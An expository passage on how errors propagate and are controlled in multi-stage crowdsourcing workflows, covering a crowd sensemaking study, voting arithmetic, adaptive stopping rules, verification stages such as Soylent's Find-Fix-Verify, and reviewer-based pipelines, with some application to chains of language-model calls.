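| Workers who filtered reports | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Relevant reports kept, of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
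| Misleading reports kept, of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant reports ignored at extraction | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Profiles (based on irrelevant reports) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Place chosen as target | Apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |
| Key facts in the story, of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(For the three-item run, the study elsewhere gives the number of misleading reports kept as three.)

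Workers who saw several reports together could connect them, and the report about the Stock Exchange passed the filter in both of the larger conditions. But at the next stage, the extractors had more text to read and ignored some reports entirely, and nobody in either condition wrote down a fact about the Stock Exchange. Repairing the first stage would still have left the requester with a wrong answer. This is a good reason to test every stage on gold-standard input instead of stopping at the earliest error, which may hide a later one.

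The perfect score for keeping relevant reports in the all-items condition is weak evidence of careful screening, because someone who marked every report as relevant without reading any would also have kept all ten relevant reports. The three workers kept 14 of the 15 reports, and two of them gave meaningless explanations for their ratings.

More context seems to have helped at the ranking stage, where people could compare places. One worker chose Springfield by eliminating the alternatives, and nobody in the two larger conditions gave a meaningless explanation. Li and colleagues consider this reasoning better than the reasoning behind the Queens apartment, although Springfield is much farther from the Stock Exchange. They recommend giving people several reports to filter, small amounts of text to extract facts from, and larger sets of facts or profiles to tag and rank.

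That advice is plausible but rests on thin evidence. Each condition went through the first four stages only once, and when all items were in one task, only three people voted at each stage. Changing the context therefore also changed who did the work and how many people did it. Some errors had nothing to do with context. For example, three of the additional stories were copied from news articles about the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

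The study also used a single mystery, which Li and colleagues chose because an earlier crowd had failed to solve it. Crowds using the original system had solved two other mysteries and were one step away from solving this one (Li, 2019, *Crowdsourced Sensemaking*). The workers needed only a 90% approval rate on Mechanical Turk, which is low for this type of research. Another workflow might lose far fewer than three in ten of its useful documents.

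### Early guesses that later workers build on

Inherited work can mislead people even when they have the original source in front of them. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010), Little, Chilton and colleagues compared workers who built on each other's results with workers who did the same task alone. Those who worked alone couldn't inherit anyone's errors, so they served as a control, much as gold-standard input does.

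One task was to transcribe twelve passages of heavily blurred text. Sixteen workers took turns on each passage and saw the most recent guess for every word, while sixteen others each started from a blank form. The program then chose the most common guess for each word. The workers who took turns got 65% of the words right and those who worked alone got 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

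The averages don't show what happened to individual passages. One began "Please do not touch anything in this house". After eight turns, workers had guessed most of the words, and their guesses made some sense together as a friendly invitation to ask for anything one needs. Eight more workers changed almost nothing, and only 30% of the words were right at the end. Several people working alone transcribed the same passage almost perfectly, so the blurring wasn't the problem. A worker on another passage complained that it was hard to see anything except the words already there.

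Little and colleagues observed that workers seldom backtracked. Each new guess had to fit the guesses around it, so a consistent but wrong version was harder to correct than a few scattered errors. The sixteen workers also agreed less than it appeared, because leaving a word alone counted as another vote for it, whether or not the worker would have read it that way independently. If the program could pick out the right guess whenever anyone had made it, the solitary workers would have reached 76% and the others 71%, though this difference could also be due to chance.

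Building on earlier work did help with other tasks. When workers described photographs, the final descriptions received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the best descriptions by people working alone. The gain seems to have come from length, since people kept adding details. Workers who saw earlier suggestions invented slightly better names for fictional companies on average, but solitary workers produced the best name for four of the six companies. For an online chat company, the first worker used "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. Only three of the corresponding fifteen names from solitary workers contained the word. In his thesis, Little describes such processes as getting stuck in local maxima, which are results that no small change improves even though a very different result would be better.

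Little and colleagues suggest starting several independent chains and continuing only with the most promising. This would limit the influence of any one early guess, if somebody can tell which chain is best. A voter who saw only the transcriptions of the blurred passage might well have preferred the polite invitation.

The way a task is split can constrain later workers even more than an early guess does, and in Turkomatic the crowd also decides how to split the task. Li and colleagues cite the system, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann described in 2012, as a case in which crowds couldn't adapt a workflow adequately and produced unsuccessful results. Having extra workers vote on how to split a task reportedly didn't give better splits either, possibly because voters judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, when a missing part is hard to notice. A requester can test the splitting stage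 like any other, by having workers carry out both the crowd's plan and an expert's and comparing the results.

### Tracing errors without knowing the answer

Most real jobs have no gold standard. An alternative is to have someone check all the stages afterward for inconsistencies, as Li, Belghith and colleagues did in *CrowdTrace*. Their tool displays the original documents and the output of every stage side by side, and an auditor can select any item to see where it came from and what later workers did with it. If workers rejected a document about a man with an unfamiliar name, and another document reveals that the name is a terrorist's alias, a worker who saw only one of the documents could not have found the omission, but an auditor who sees both can, even without knowing the solution.

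Nineteen people with no experience of crowdsourcing each spent up to an hour auditing a crowd's attempt at a similar 15-document mystery. Two of the researchers, who had the solution, had listed 26 important problems in the crowd's work. Together, the auditors found all 26, and 15 of the problems were each found by six or more people. All nineteen noticed a missing alias, but only one noticed that the final story left out a fact about a terrorist.

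One auditor would therefore miss a good deal, and it is hard to predict what. Three of the problems were irrelevant documents that should have been filtered out, and the researchers considered them about equally difficult. Thirteen auditors found one, twelve found another, and five found the third. The errors could also mislead the auditors who were supposed to find them, and one auditor spent most of his time trying to work out how an irrelevant person was involved in the attack.

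The auditors wrote 110 new tasks asking crowd workers to fix the problems the auditors had found. Of the 330 workers who assessed these tasks, 77% rated the problem description clear or very clear. These ratings don't measure how many errors the new tasks would have corrected.

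## Buying reliability with repeated answers and votes

A twenty-step chain needs an error rate of about 0.26% per step to be right 95% of the time. Few microtask workers are that accurate, so requesters often pay for repeated answers to the same question and take a vote. This can work very well, but the cost depends heavily on how accurate the workers are.

### The error of a majority vote

Suppose three workers answer the same yes/no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time, or if all three are, which happens 0.1% of the time. The vote therefore has an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single worker.

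In general, let m workers vote, with m odd so that there are no ties, and let each be right with probability p. The probability that exactly j of them are wrong is C(m, j)·(1 − p)^j·p^(m−j), where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j workers out of m. Adding this up for every j above m/2 gives the error of the vote:

| Answers | Workers 60% accurate | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
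| 3 | 35.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 16.3% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 12.6% | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 0.089% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 5.0% | 0.42% | 0.0034% |
| 21 | 17.4% | 2.6% | 0.097% | 0.00014% |

Nine answers cut the error more than a hundredfold if the workers are 90% accurate, but only by a third if they are 60% accurate.

The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the workers' edge over chance, p − ½, so halving the edge quadruples the votes. This is because each answer adds an average of 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number of answers. The number of votes grows much more slowly with the reliability the requester wants, because each additional pair of answers cuts the remaining error by a roughly constant factor.

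Suppose a step is decided by a majority vote of m independent answers, each correct with probability p > ½. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, the vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−2m(p−½)²), so ln(1/ε)/(2(p − ½)²) answers are enough to bring its error down to ε. To keep the total error of a chain of n steps within δ, it is enough to keep the error of each step within δ/n. The whole chain then needs at most n·ln(n/δ)/(2(p − ½)²) answers, apart from rounding.

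The formula has the right form but overestimates how many answers are needed. For the 20-step chain with 70% accurate answers, it gives 75 answers per step, when 45 are enough.

The number of votes needed per step grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer chain needs only a few more votes at each step. If workers are 90% accurate, a 20-step chain needs nine votes per step to have at least a 95% chance of being entirely correct, while a 2,000-step chain needs 17. The total rises from 180 answers to 34,000, about 189 times as many for a chain 100 times as long.

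If there are more than two possible answers, voting can work even when workers are right less than half of the time. Fang, Sun and colleagues, in *On the Cost Complexity of Crowdsourcing*, credit Wang and Zhou (2016) with a formula for this case. With K possible answers, (2/γ²)·ln((K − 1)/ε) votes are enough, where γ is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. For yes/no questions, this is the same as the formula above. Workers who are right only 40% of the time, with errors spread evenly over six wrong answers, have a γ of 0.3, the same as workers who answer yes/no questions with 65% accuracy.

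### Crowds in which some workers are better than others

Some crowd workers are careful and others click at random, and a requester who could tell them apart would give the careful workers' votes more weight. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how the cost of the best possible method grows for yes/no tasks. They describe a crowd by a number, q, the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is the probability that a worker answers correctly. (2p − 1)² is 1 for a worker who is always right and 0 for one who guesses.

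They proved that an error rate of ε takes about (1/q)·log(1/ε) answers per task, up to a constant factor.

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, 28 workers judged which of two colors was closer to a third, and q was about 0.175. That value fits both a crowd in which everyone is right 71% of the time and one in which 17.5% of the workers are always right and the rest guess, for an average accuracy of only 59%. Majority voting does much worse in the second crowd because it counts guesses as much as reliable answers. Its cost there grows with 1/q² (about 33) instead of 1/q (about 6).

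To do better, a requester has to learn which workers are reliable without knowing the right answers. Karger and colleagues give each worker a batch of tasks and assign the batches at random. A program takes a weighted vote on each task, gives more weight to workers whose answers on their other tasks match the votes there, and repeats.

This works only if the batches are large enough to compare workers. When each worker does just a few tasks, the cost grows with 1/q² again. In the bomb plot study's main comparison, for example, each filtering worker rated a single report, so there was no way to work out whose ratings deserved more weight.

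Their lower bound comes from considering a crowd in which a share q of the workers is always right and the rest guess. Even a requester who knows which workers are guessing can only guess at a task's answer if all the workers who answered it were guessing. With a fixed number ℓ of answers per task, the chance of an error is therefore ½(1 − q)^ℓ. At q = 0.175, bringing this below 0.25% takes 28 answers per task. Better methods of combining the answers can't lower this number, because guesses contain no information. Karger and colleagues also proved that, for the least favorable crowd with a given q, using earlier answers to choose each new worker's tasks can't improve on (1/q)·log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor.

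This result rules out less than it may seem to, because the constant factor can be large. The paper's guarantee for its own method requires (32/q)·ln(2/ε) answers per task, which is over 1,200 at q = 0.175 and an error rate of 0.25%. The result is a good guide to how costs grow but can't be used to calculate actual costs.

It also assumes that every worker comes once and never returns. A requester who can call back the reliable ones isn't bound by it, which is why Karger and colleagues recommend good reputation systems. (Higher pay may not be a substitute. They cite a study by Mason and Watts in which it brought faster answers but no better ones.)

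Even if workers never return, a requester can manage with fewer answers when some workers are always right and the rest guess. The requester gives the same hundred tasks to one worker after another until two of them agree on every answer. Two guessers would almost never do that, so the matching answers are almost certainly right. If q is the fraction of workers who are always right, this takes about 2/q answers per task, however small an error rate the requester wants, but the method fails if no worker is always right.

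The tasks in this model are also all equally difficult. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, let some tasks be more ambiguous than others, and adapting to earlier answers then helps a good deal. A requester who fixes the number of answers beforehand has to give every task as many as the hardest one needs, while one who adapts can settle the easy tasks early and spend the rest of the budget on the hard ones. In one of their examples, even workers who make no mistakes of their own would see the right answer only 90% of the time on two-fifths of the tasks, 80% on another two-fifths and 60% on the remaining fifth. By their formula, adapting saves a factor of about 3.7 in this case, ignoring constants.

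### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Collecting a fixed number of votes wastes some of them. If the first five of nine workers agree, the other four can't change the result. Stopping as soon as one answer has five votes gives the same result as collecting all nine, and it takes 5.6 answers on average when workers are 90% accurate. Over 20 steps, that is an average of 111 answers instead of 180.

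A requester can save more by watching the lead. The rule is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To see why, consider any sequence of answers that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong answers throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right answers than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio of the wrong answer's chance of winning to the right answer's. With 90% accuracy and a lead of three, the ratio is (1/9)³, or 1 to 729.

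The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per answer on average, so a vote takes about k/(2p − 1) answers. Because the wrong answer sometimes wins, the exact average is slightly lower, at k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the probability that the right answer wins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this rule with language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They also give the smallest sufficient lead for a chain of n steps as ln((1 − δ)^(−1/n) − 1)/ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

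These are the costs of making the 20-step chain right at least 95% of the time:

| Accuracy of one answer | Fixed votes per step | Answers for the chain | Lead required | Average answers for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 193 | 3,860 | 15 | 1,493 |
| 70% | 45 | 900 | 8 | 399 |
| 80% | 19 | 380 | 5 | 166 |
| 90% | 9 | 180 | 3 | 75 |

The last row slightly overstates the advantage of the lead rule, because nine votes make the chain 98.2% reliable and a lead of three makes it 97.3% reliable. Seven votes would take 140 answers and make the chain 94.7% reliable, just short of the target. The lead rule's 75 answers are still little more than half of 140. Karger and colleagues would not count this saving as an improvement, because their result ignores constant factors, but a requester paying for the answers would.

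The table also shows the value of finding better workers or writing clearer instructions. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% cuts the cost by more than 80%, so the requester could pay better workers up to five times as much per answer and still save money.

Collecting answers until one leads by a set margin also gives difficult steps more answers automatically. Suppose workers are always right on half of the steps and 80% accurate on the other half, for an average that is still 90%. The chain is right 82% of the time with nine votes per step, which still takes 180 answers, and 86% of the time with a required lead of three, which takes about 78. Both success rates are far below what they would be if workers were 90% accurate on every step, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the difficult half.

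The main drawback is delay. A requester can ask for the first three answers at once, because no vote can end with fewer, but must see them before deciding whether to ask for more. In a chain, the next step can't start until the vote ends.

The requester also needs a good estimate of the accuracy. If it is really 70% and the required lead is still three, the chain is right only 22% of the time. The requester could notice the error, however, because votes would then take 6.4 answers on average instead of 3.7.

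### Which tasks need the extra logarithm

Without errors, a chain of n steps needs n answers. Voting raises this to about n·log(n/δ), and it isn't obvious that every task needs the extra logarithmic factor.

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in machines whose parts sometimes fail at random (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, 1956). He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires instead of one, and using majority votes within the bundle to keep errors from building up. The chance that a bundle fails falls roughly exponentially with its size, so the bundles need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of parts. But the parts that take the votes can fail too, so the method works only if they are accurate enough. This is less of a problem in crowd workflows, because an ordinary program counts the votes.

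Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, determined how many unreliable answers various tasks need. One of the tasks that needs more is parity, which means deciding whether the number of "yes" answers among n questions is odd or even. A single mistake reverses the result, so the final answer to every question has to be reliable, and the total number of answers collected grows in proportion to n·log n. Finding out whether any of the n answers is "yes" takes fewer. A requester can ask each question a few times, set aside those that look like a clear "no", and ask the rest more times. Few questions remain in the later rounds, so the total grows only in proportion to n.

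Search avoids the extra logarithm in a different way. Suppose a searcher looks for a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly asking whether it comes before or after the middle of the remaining part. A wrong answer leads to a part that doesn't contain the name. Further questions about the ends of that part will probably reveal this, and the searcher can go back. Mistakes add some questions, but no single answer has to be very reliable.

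Sorting n items takes about n·log n comparisons even if nobody makes a mistake, and voting on each comparison would multiply that by another factor of log n. Inserting the items one at a time, with a search that can go back to earlier steps when an answer looks wrong, keeps the total proportional to n·log n.

Plant identification could allow backtracking, as some search algorithms do. Ferns have no petals, so if a worker is asked about the petals of a fern, an earlier answer was probably wrong, and the worker could send the photograph back. This wouldn't help if the questions still seemed to make sense after a wrong answer.

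Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyze chains of model calls in which the steps after a mistake always look just as they would have on the right path. The program receives no signal that a step was right or wrong and can't return to an earlier one. They proved that such a chain needs on the order of n·log(n/δ)/γ² calls, even if the program can decide at each step how many samples to take. For 20 steps, 70% accuracy and a total error of 5%, their lower bound is about 122 calls. Voting at each step until one answer leads by eight takes about 400 calls, which is within a factor of about three of the best possible.

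A perfect check after each step removes the logarithm from the cost. The program repeats each step until the check accepts the answer. On average, a chain of n steps then costs as much as n(1 + c)/(1 − ε) answers, where ε is the error rate of one answer and c is the price of a check relative to an answer. If a check costs as much as an answer, the 20-step chain costs as much as about 44 answers at 90% accuracy and 57 at 70%, and it never fails. At 70% accuracy, voting costs seven times as much and still fails occasionally.

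When checks are imperfect, the cost per step again grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, because a long chain needs several checks per answer. Suppose the answers are 90% accurate, and checkers accept 10% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones. With one check per answer, the chain is right 78% of the time. With two, it is right 97% of the time, the same as voting with a lead of three. If the requester always pays for both checks and each costs as much as an answer, the total cost is about that of 82 answers, slightly more than the 75 for voting. So a check is worth buying if it is cheaper than doing the step again, or more accurate.

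A perfect check can also cover several steps, and if it finds an error, the program redoes all of them. Checking more often costs more but reduces the work that has to be redone after an error. Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval is roughly the square root of c/ε if a check costs the same however many steps it covers. For the 20-step chain at 90% accuracy, if a check costs the same as one answer, checking every second step costs about as much as 37 answers, compared with 44 for checking every step and 173 for checking only at the end.

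They tested this with GPT-6 Astra, a language model that got about 4.9% of the steps wrong in a 16-step arithmetic chain. Their decision rule, fixed beforehand, led them to check every four steps. Checking at that interval failed on one of 100 new chains and used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as they had forecast. But the check relied on an ordinary program that could compute the correct result of each segment, and such programs seldom exist for crowd work.

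### What voting takes for granted

This voting arithmetic assumes that the answers to a step are independent. Workers who all consult the same language model break this assumption, and so can repeated samples from one model. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of wrong samples varied sharply between points in the chain, so a single error rate didn't describe their data.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that errors were not independent in their run of more than a million model steps. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher, although discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced it. One step took 18 votes for no apparent reason.

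The program must also recognize when two answers are the same, which is seldom possible with free text. On the step that took 18 votes, strict matching may have helped by accident. Two of the wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers. But strict matching is usually just as likely to split the votes for the right answer.

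Finally, voting helps only if workers are more likely to give the right answer than any wrong one. If workers are right only 40% of the time on a yes/no question, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

Khetan and Oh exclude this case by defining the correct answer as the one most of the crowd would give. That definition is reasonable if the requester wants to know what people think of a picture, but it doesn't help if most people misread the same handwritten word.

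Such systematic errors are easy to overlook. If workers are 91% accurate on 98% of the steps and 40% accurate on the remaining 2%, their average accuracy is still 90%. Karger and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know the quality of the crowd run the whole job twice and stop adding workers once the two sets of results almost always agree. This check would miss a systematic error, because both sets would contain the same wrong answer.

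Suppose each step of the 20-step chain has a 2% chance of being one on which most workers make the same mistake. Even if the requester buys enough votes to remove every other error, the chain is right only if it contains no such step, which has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A lead of three already brings the chain to 65%, so more votes can add only two percentage points. Halving the share of these steps to 1%, perhaps by rewording the question or using a different kind of worker, would raise the limit to 82%. To reach 95%, the requester would have to get the share below 0.26%, the same figure that the step error rate had to meet in the first place.

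## Checking open-ended work with a verification stage

Voting doesn't help much with open-ended work because good answers rarely match. Three workers asked to shorten "Visitors should buy their tickets online" might write "Buy tickets online", "Please book online" and "Get tickets on our website". All three are acceptable, but each would get only one vote.

Replacing the open-ended task with a series of yes/no questions is often expensive. *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives the example of drawing a box around an object in a photograph. One person can simply draw the box, but producing it by asking whether the object is in a given part of the picture could take hundreds or thousands of questions. It is usually cheaper to have one person do the work and others verify it.

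### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) added three crowd-powered tools to Microsoft Word. Shortn shortens text, Crowdproof corrects it, and the Human Macro passes on to workers any request the user writes in plain English. Bernstein and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks on Mechanical Turk were poor.

Some workers did too little. One person who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", probably because it was the one word a web browser would have underlined. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase inserted ten alternatives into the sentence.

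Find-Fix-Verify limits what each worker can do. In Shortn, it has three stages:

1. **Find:** Ten workers read a paragraph, and each marks at least one passage that could be shorter without changing the meaning. The program keeps every passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix:** Five workers rewrite each of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences that contain the passage. They also vote on whether to cut it entirely.
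3. **Verify:** Five other workers see the different rewrites in random order, with the changes highlighted. Each picks at least one that has significant spelling, grammar or style problems and at least one that significantly changes the meaning. The program removes any rewrite that a majority objects to.

Crowdproof uses the same stages, but its Verify workers vote for the best correction, because the tool needs one to suggest first.

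Under the 20% rule, a passage moves to the next stage if at least two of ten workers mark it. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing the apostrophe in "Monday's", at least two will mark it 85% of the time. At least six would mark it only 5% of the time. A low threshold also lets through some passages that need no change, but, as in the bomb plot study, these are easier to deal with later than omissions.

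Bernstein and colleagues had different workers find and fix mistakes because a lazy worker doing both would always choose the easiest mistake. A worker given a highlighted passage has to work on that passage. Separating the tasks also lets the program identify which edits are attempts to solve the same problem, so it can offer them as alternatives. But lazy workers can still mark only the easiest mistakes at the Find stage.

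Several drafts are necessary because some will be bad. If 30% of drafts are bad and the errors are independent, three drafts will all be bad 2.7% of the time, and five drafts only 0.2% of the time. The user will therefore almost always have a good rewrite available, provided the workers in the Verify stage can recognize it.

### What a shortened paragraph cost

Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average: $0.55 to find an average of two passages, $0.48 to rewrite them and $0.38 to check the rewrites. Bernstein and colleagues paid 8 cents for each Find task, 5 cents for each Fix task and 4 cents for each Verify task, so each paragraph took about 26 paid answers. About seven people looked for passages, about five rewrote each passage, and about five checked each passage's rewrites.

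There were fewer than ten at the Find stage because the program could move on after 20 minutes if at least six people had answered. (The paper also lists numbers of workers for each text, which average about 52 per paragraph. That would mean average pay of under 3 cents, less than the lowest stated rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The median times for the three stages add up to 118 seconds of work and 18.5 minutes of waiting for people to accept the tasks. Each additional stage adds another wait, and some waits were much longer. Paragraphs from one highly technical text took between two and eight hours.

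Crowdproof cost more, at $3.40 per paragraph, because the test paragraphs contained many mistakes and each marked passage needed its own Fix and Verify workers.

### The errors that survived

In the test of Shortn, workers suggested 126 shortenings, and 37 of them were ungrammatical. Several people then voted on each suggestion in the Verify stage, which removed 19 of the ungrammatical ones but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. The share of grammatical suggestions rose only from 71% to 80%. If a user accepts one approved rewrite for each of two passages in a paragraph, both rewrites are grammatical only about 65% of the time, assuming independent errors.

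These figures probably make the Verify workers look somewhat worse than they were. They also had to object to rewrites that changed the meaning, so some of the 15 grammatical suggestions that were rejected may have deserved it. However, some of the 74 grammatical suggestions that passed may also have changed the meaning.

Other errors came from the way the workflow divided the text. When workers voted to cut a passage, nobody could smooth over the gap, which often left capitalization and punctuation errors. In one technical sentence, two people working on different passages made cuts that might each have worked alone but didn't fit together. One removed the words in parentheses and the other removed the main phrase. Workers don't judge the reassembled paragraph in any of the three stages, so a requester who wants to catch such errors needs another check at the end. Kittur (2015), in *Corralling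 Crowd Power*, a commentary on the system, also names changes to large areas, or to separate but related ones, as an important limitation.

Crowdproof's weakness was instead its Find stage, which caught only 33 of the 49 errors in the test texts. Workers then fixed 29 of those 33 (88%), or 59% of all the errors. Of the 20 that remained, 16 had never reached a corrector. The other four each shared a passage with a more noticeable error, and workers fixed only that one. Adding more checkers could have helped with at most those four.

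The Human Macro had no Verify stage. Ten people and one of the researchers wrote requests, and five workers carried out each one. Workers understood what the user wanted 88% of the time, but only 70.8% of the results were flawless. Some workers, for example, changed every verb but one to the present tense, a mistake that a user could easily overlook.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. Crowdproof provides some support for this. Of the 62 different corrections that workers suggested, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the voters usually chose a good one. But counting each different correction once probably exaggerates how bad the drafts were. When "there" should be "their", for example, all the workers who get it right suggest the same correction, while those who get it wrong may suggest different ones.

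Shortn provides less support. About 29% of the writers' suggestions were ungrammatical, and the checkers' combined verdicts on grammar were wrong 26% of the time. Choosing the best of several corrections may be easier than deciding whether each one is acceptable.

### The arithmetic of a checker

Suppose 70% of drafts are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, the checker accepts 63 good ones and 6 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted drafts are good. If the requester orders a new draft after every rejection, getting one accepted draft takes an average of about 1.45 drafts (100/69) and the same number of checks.

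A check multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is good by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for good drafts to that for bad ones. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds from 7 to 3 before the check to 10.5 to 1 after acceptance. A checker who accepts 45% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones has the same ratio, so the results would be equally reliable but cost twice as much.

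With several checkers, the requester can also choose how many have to approve. These are the results if the checkers' errors are independent and every checker sees every draft:

| Rule | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are good | Drafts per accepted draft | Checks per accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| One checker | 90% | 20% | 91% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
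| Majority of three | 97% | 10% | 96% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 98% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| All of three | 73% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Requiring two checkers to both approve gives a better result than a majority vote of three, with fewer checks. But it rejects more good drafts, so this rule suits work that is cheap to redo. A majority vote wastes fewer drafts, which matters when they are expensive. Asking the checkers one at a time saves money under either rule. A majority of three often needs only the first two verdicts, which reduces the 4.2 checks to about 3.1.

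Shortn's Verify stage accepted 83% of the grammatical rewrites and 49% of the ungrammatical ones. Grammatical rewrites were therefore only 1.7 times as likely to be accepted, even though a whole panel decided each verdict. Adding a second panel with the same ratio and independent errors would raise the share of grammatical rewrites among accepted ones from 80% to 88%. The requester would do better to find out why the first panel accepted about half of the ungrammatical rewrites.

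### When a check is worth its price

A single check per draft reduces bad results from 30% to 9% in this example. It raises the cost of each result from the price of one draft to 1.45 × (1 + c) times that price, where c is the price of a check divided by the price of a draft. If a check costs a fifth as much as a draft, it is worthwhile when a bad result would cost the requester at least 3.5 times as much as a draft. If a check costs as much as a draft, a bad result has to cost about nine times as much as a draft.

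Voting is the alternative to checking when a program can compare the answers. If a checker is exactly as accurate as the person answering a yes/no question and costs the same, checking each answer once works no better than collecting votes until one answer leads by two, because in both cases the requester pays for pairs of judgments until the two in a pair agree. At 70% accuracy, both methods are right 84% of the time and cost as much as 3.4 answers on average. The checker in the table is more accurate than the drafters, so checking is right 91% of the time for the price of 2.9 answers, even if c is 1. Voting until one answer leads by three is right 93% of the time but costs 6.4 answers.

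*Analyzing Costs and Accuracy of Validation Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Hirth, Hoßfeld and Tran-Gia, 2012) uses a model to compare majority decision (ordinary voting) with a control group. With a control group, one worker does the task and several others judge the result. If a majority of them don't approve it, a new worker repeats the task. The model adds a penalty for approving bad work, because doing so encourages cheating, and another for rejecting good work, because that drives away honest workers.

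With groups of five, the majority decision was always cheaper than the control group for routine tasks, where an answer and a check each cost 1 unit. The control group was always cheaper for a creative task where an answer cost 5 units, a check cost 1 and the penalty for approving bad work was 20. When checks also cost 5, the control group was cheaper only if more than 52% of submissions were wrong.

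The creative task was to write posts that covertly advertised a product in web forums. No two workers would write the same post, so a majority decision wouldn't be possible. The cost comparison is therefore more useful for expensive tasks whose answers can match, such as looking up a hard-to-find fact.

Hirth and colleagues state that a majority vote and a control group are equally good at detecting wrong work. This holds for a single verdict, since they assume that checkers are wrong as often as the people who do the task. But the control group's final results are better because most rejected submissions are wrong. If everyone is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five gives the right answer 84% of the time, while 92% of the submissions accepted by a control group of five are right. Ignoring penalties, and assuming the requester pays everyone, the control group in this example is also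 cheaper if a check costs less than about 43% as much as an answer.

Control groups become expensive when judging is difficult. Hirth and colleagues calculate that if 40% of judgments are wrong, a requester needs about 40 checkers for the group to reach the right verdict 90% of the time. Summaries, for example, are inherently hard to judge. To tell whether one leaves out anything important, a checker has to read the original, which may have been most of the summarizer's work. A checker who doesn't read the original can judge only whether the summary is well written.

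### Trusted reviewers for long tasks

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a company's workflow for much longer tasks, such as turning a restaurant's menu into structured data. If automatic extraction fails, a worker may spend hours typing in the contents. Choosing between transcripts by vote would be hard, because two careful ones could still differ in punctuation or capital letters. Splitting the menu into microtasks is also hard, because a price may apply to a whole section. Haas and colleagues estimate that having one worker do the whole task usually costs significantly less than collecting redundant answers to every microtask.

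In Argonaut, one entry-level worker does the task, and a more experienced worker may review it. Reviewers can correct the work themselves or send it back with comments, so the requester doesn't lose a mostly good transcript because of a few wrong prices, as would happen if reviewers could only accept or reject it. The company promotes workers to reviewer based on their speed and the quality of their weaker tasks, and the best reviewers check other reviewers.

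The workflow used an average of 1.56 workers per task. Most tasks needed little correction, so a statistical model predicted how much a reviewer would change each one, and the program sent the tasks with the largest predicted changes to reviewers. With one review for every five tasks, this caught 118% more errors than checking tasks at random. With two reviews for every five tasks, it caught 54% more. The gain shrinks as more tasks are reviewed because random checks also catch more of the errors.

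An "error" here is any line that a reviewer changed, and reviewers can be wrong. Two of the researchers compared the versions from before and after review, without knowing which was which, for 71 tasks in which the reviewer had changed more than 5% of the lines. They judged the reviewed version better in 51, worse in 7 and no different in 13. Some of the errors in the comparison with random checks may therefore have been harmless, or correct lines that the reviewer made worse.

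A second review mostly found problems in tasks that the first reviewer had changed little. Among 39,180 tasks reviewed twice, only about a quarter of the fifth that changed most in the second review were also in the fifth that changed most in the first. So a reviewer making few changes is weak evidence that the work was good. Haas and colleagues suggest that second reviewers may be more skilled, notice different types of errors, or bring fresh attention after the first reviewer's has lapsed.

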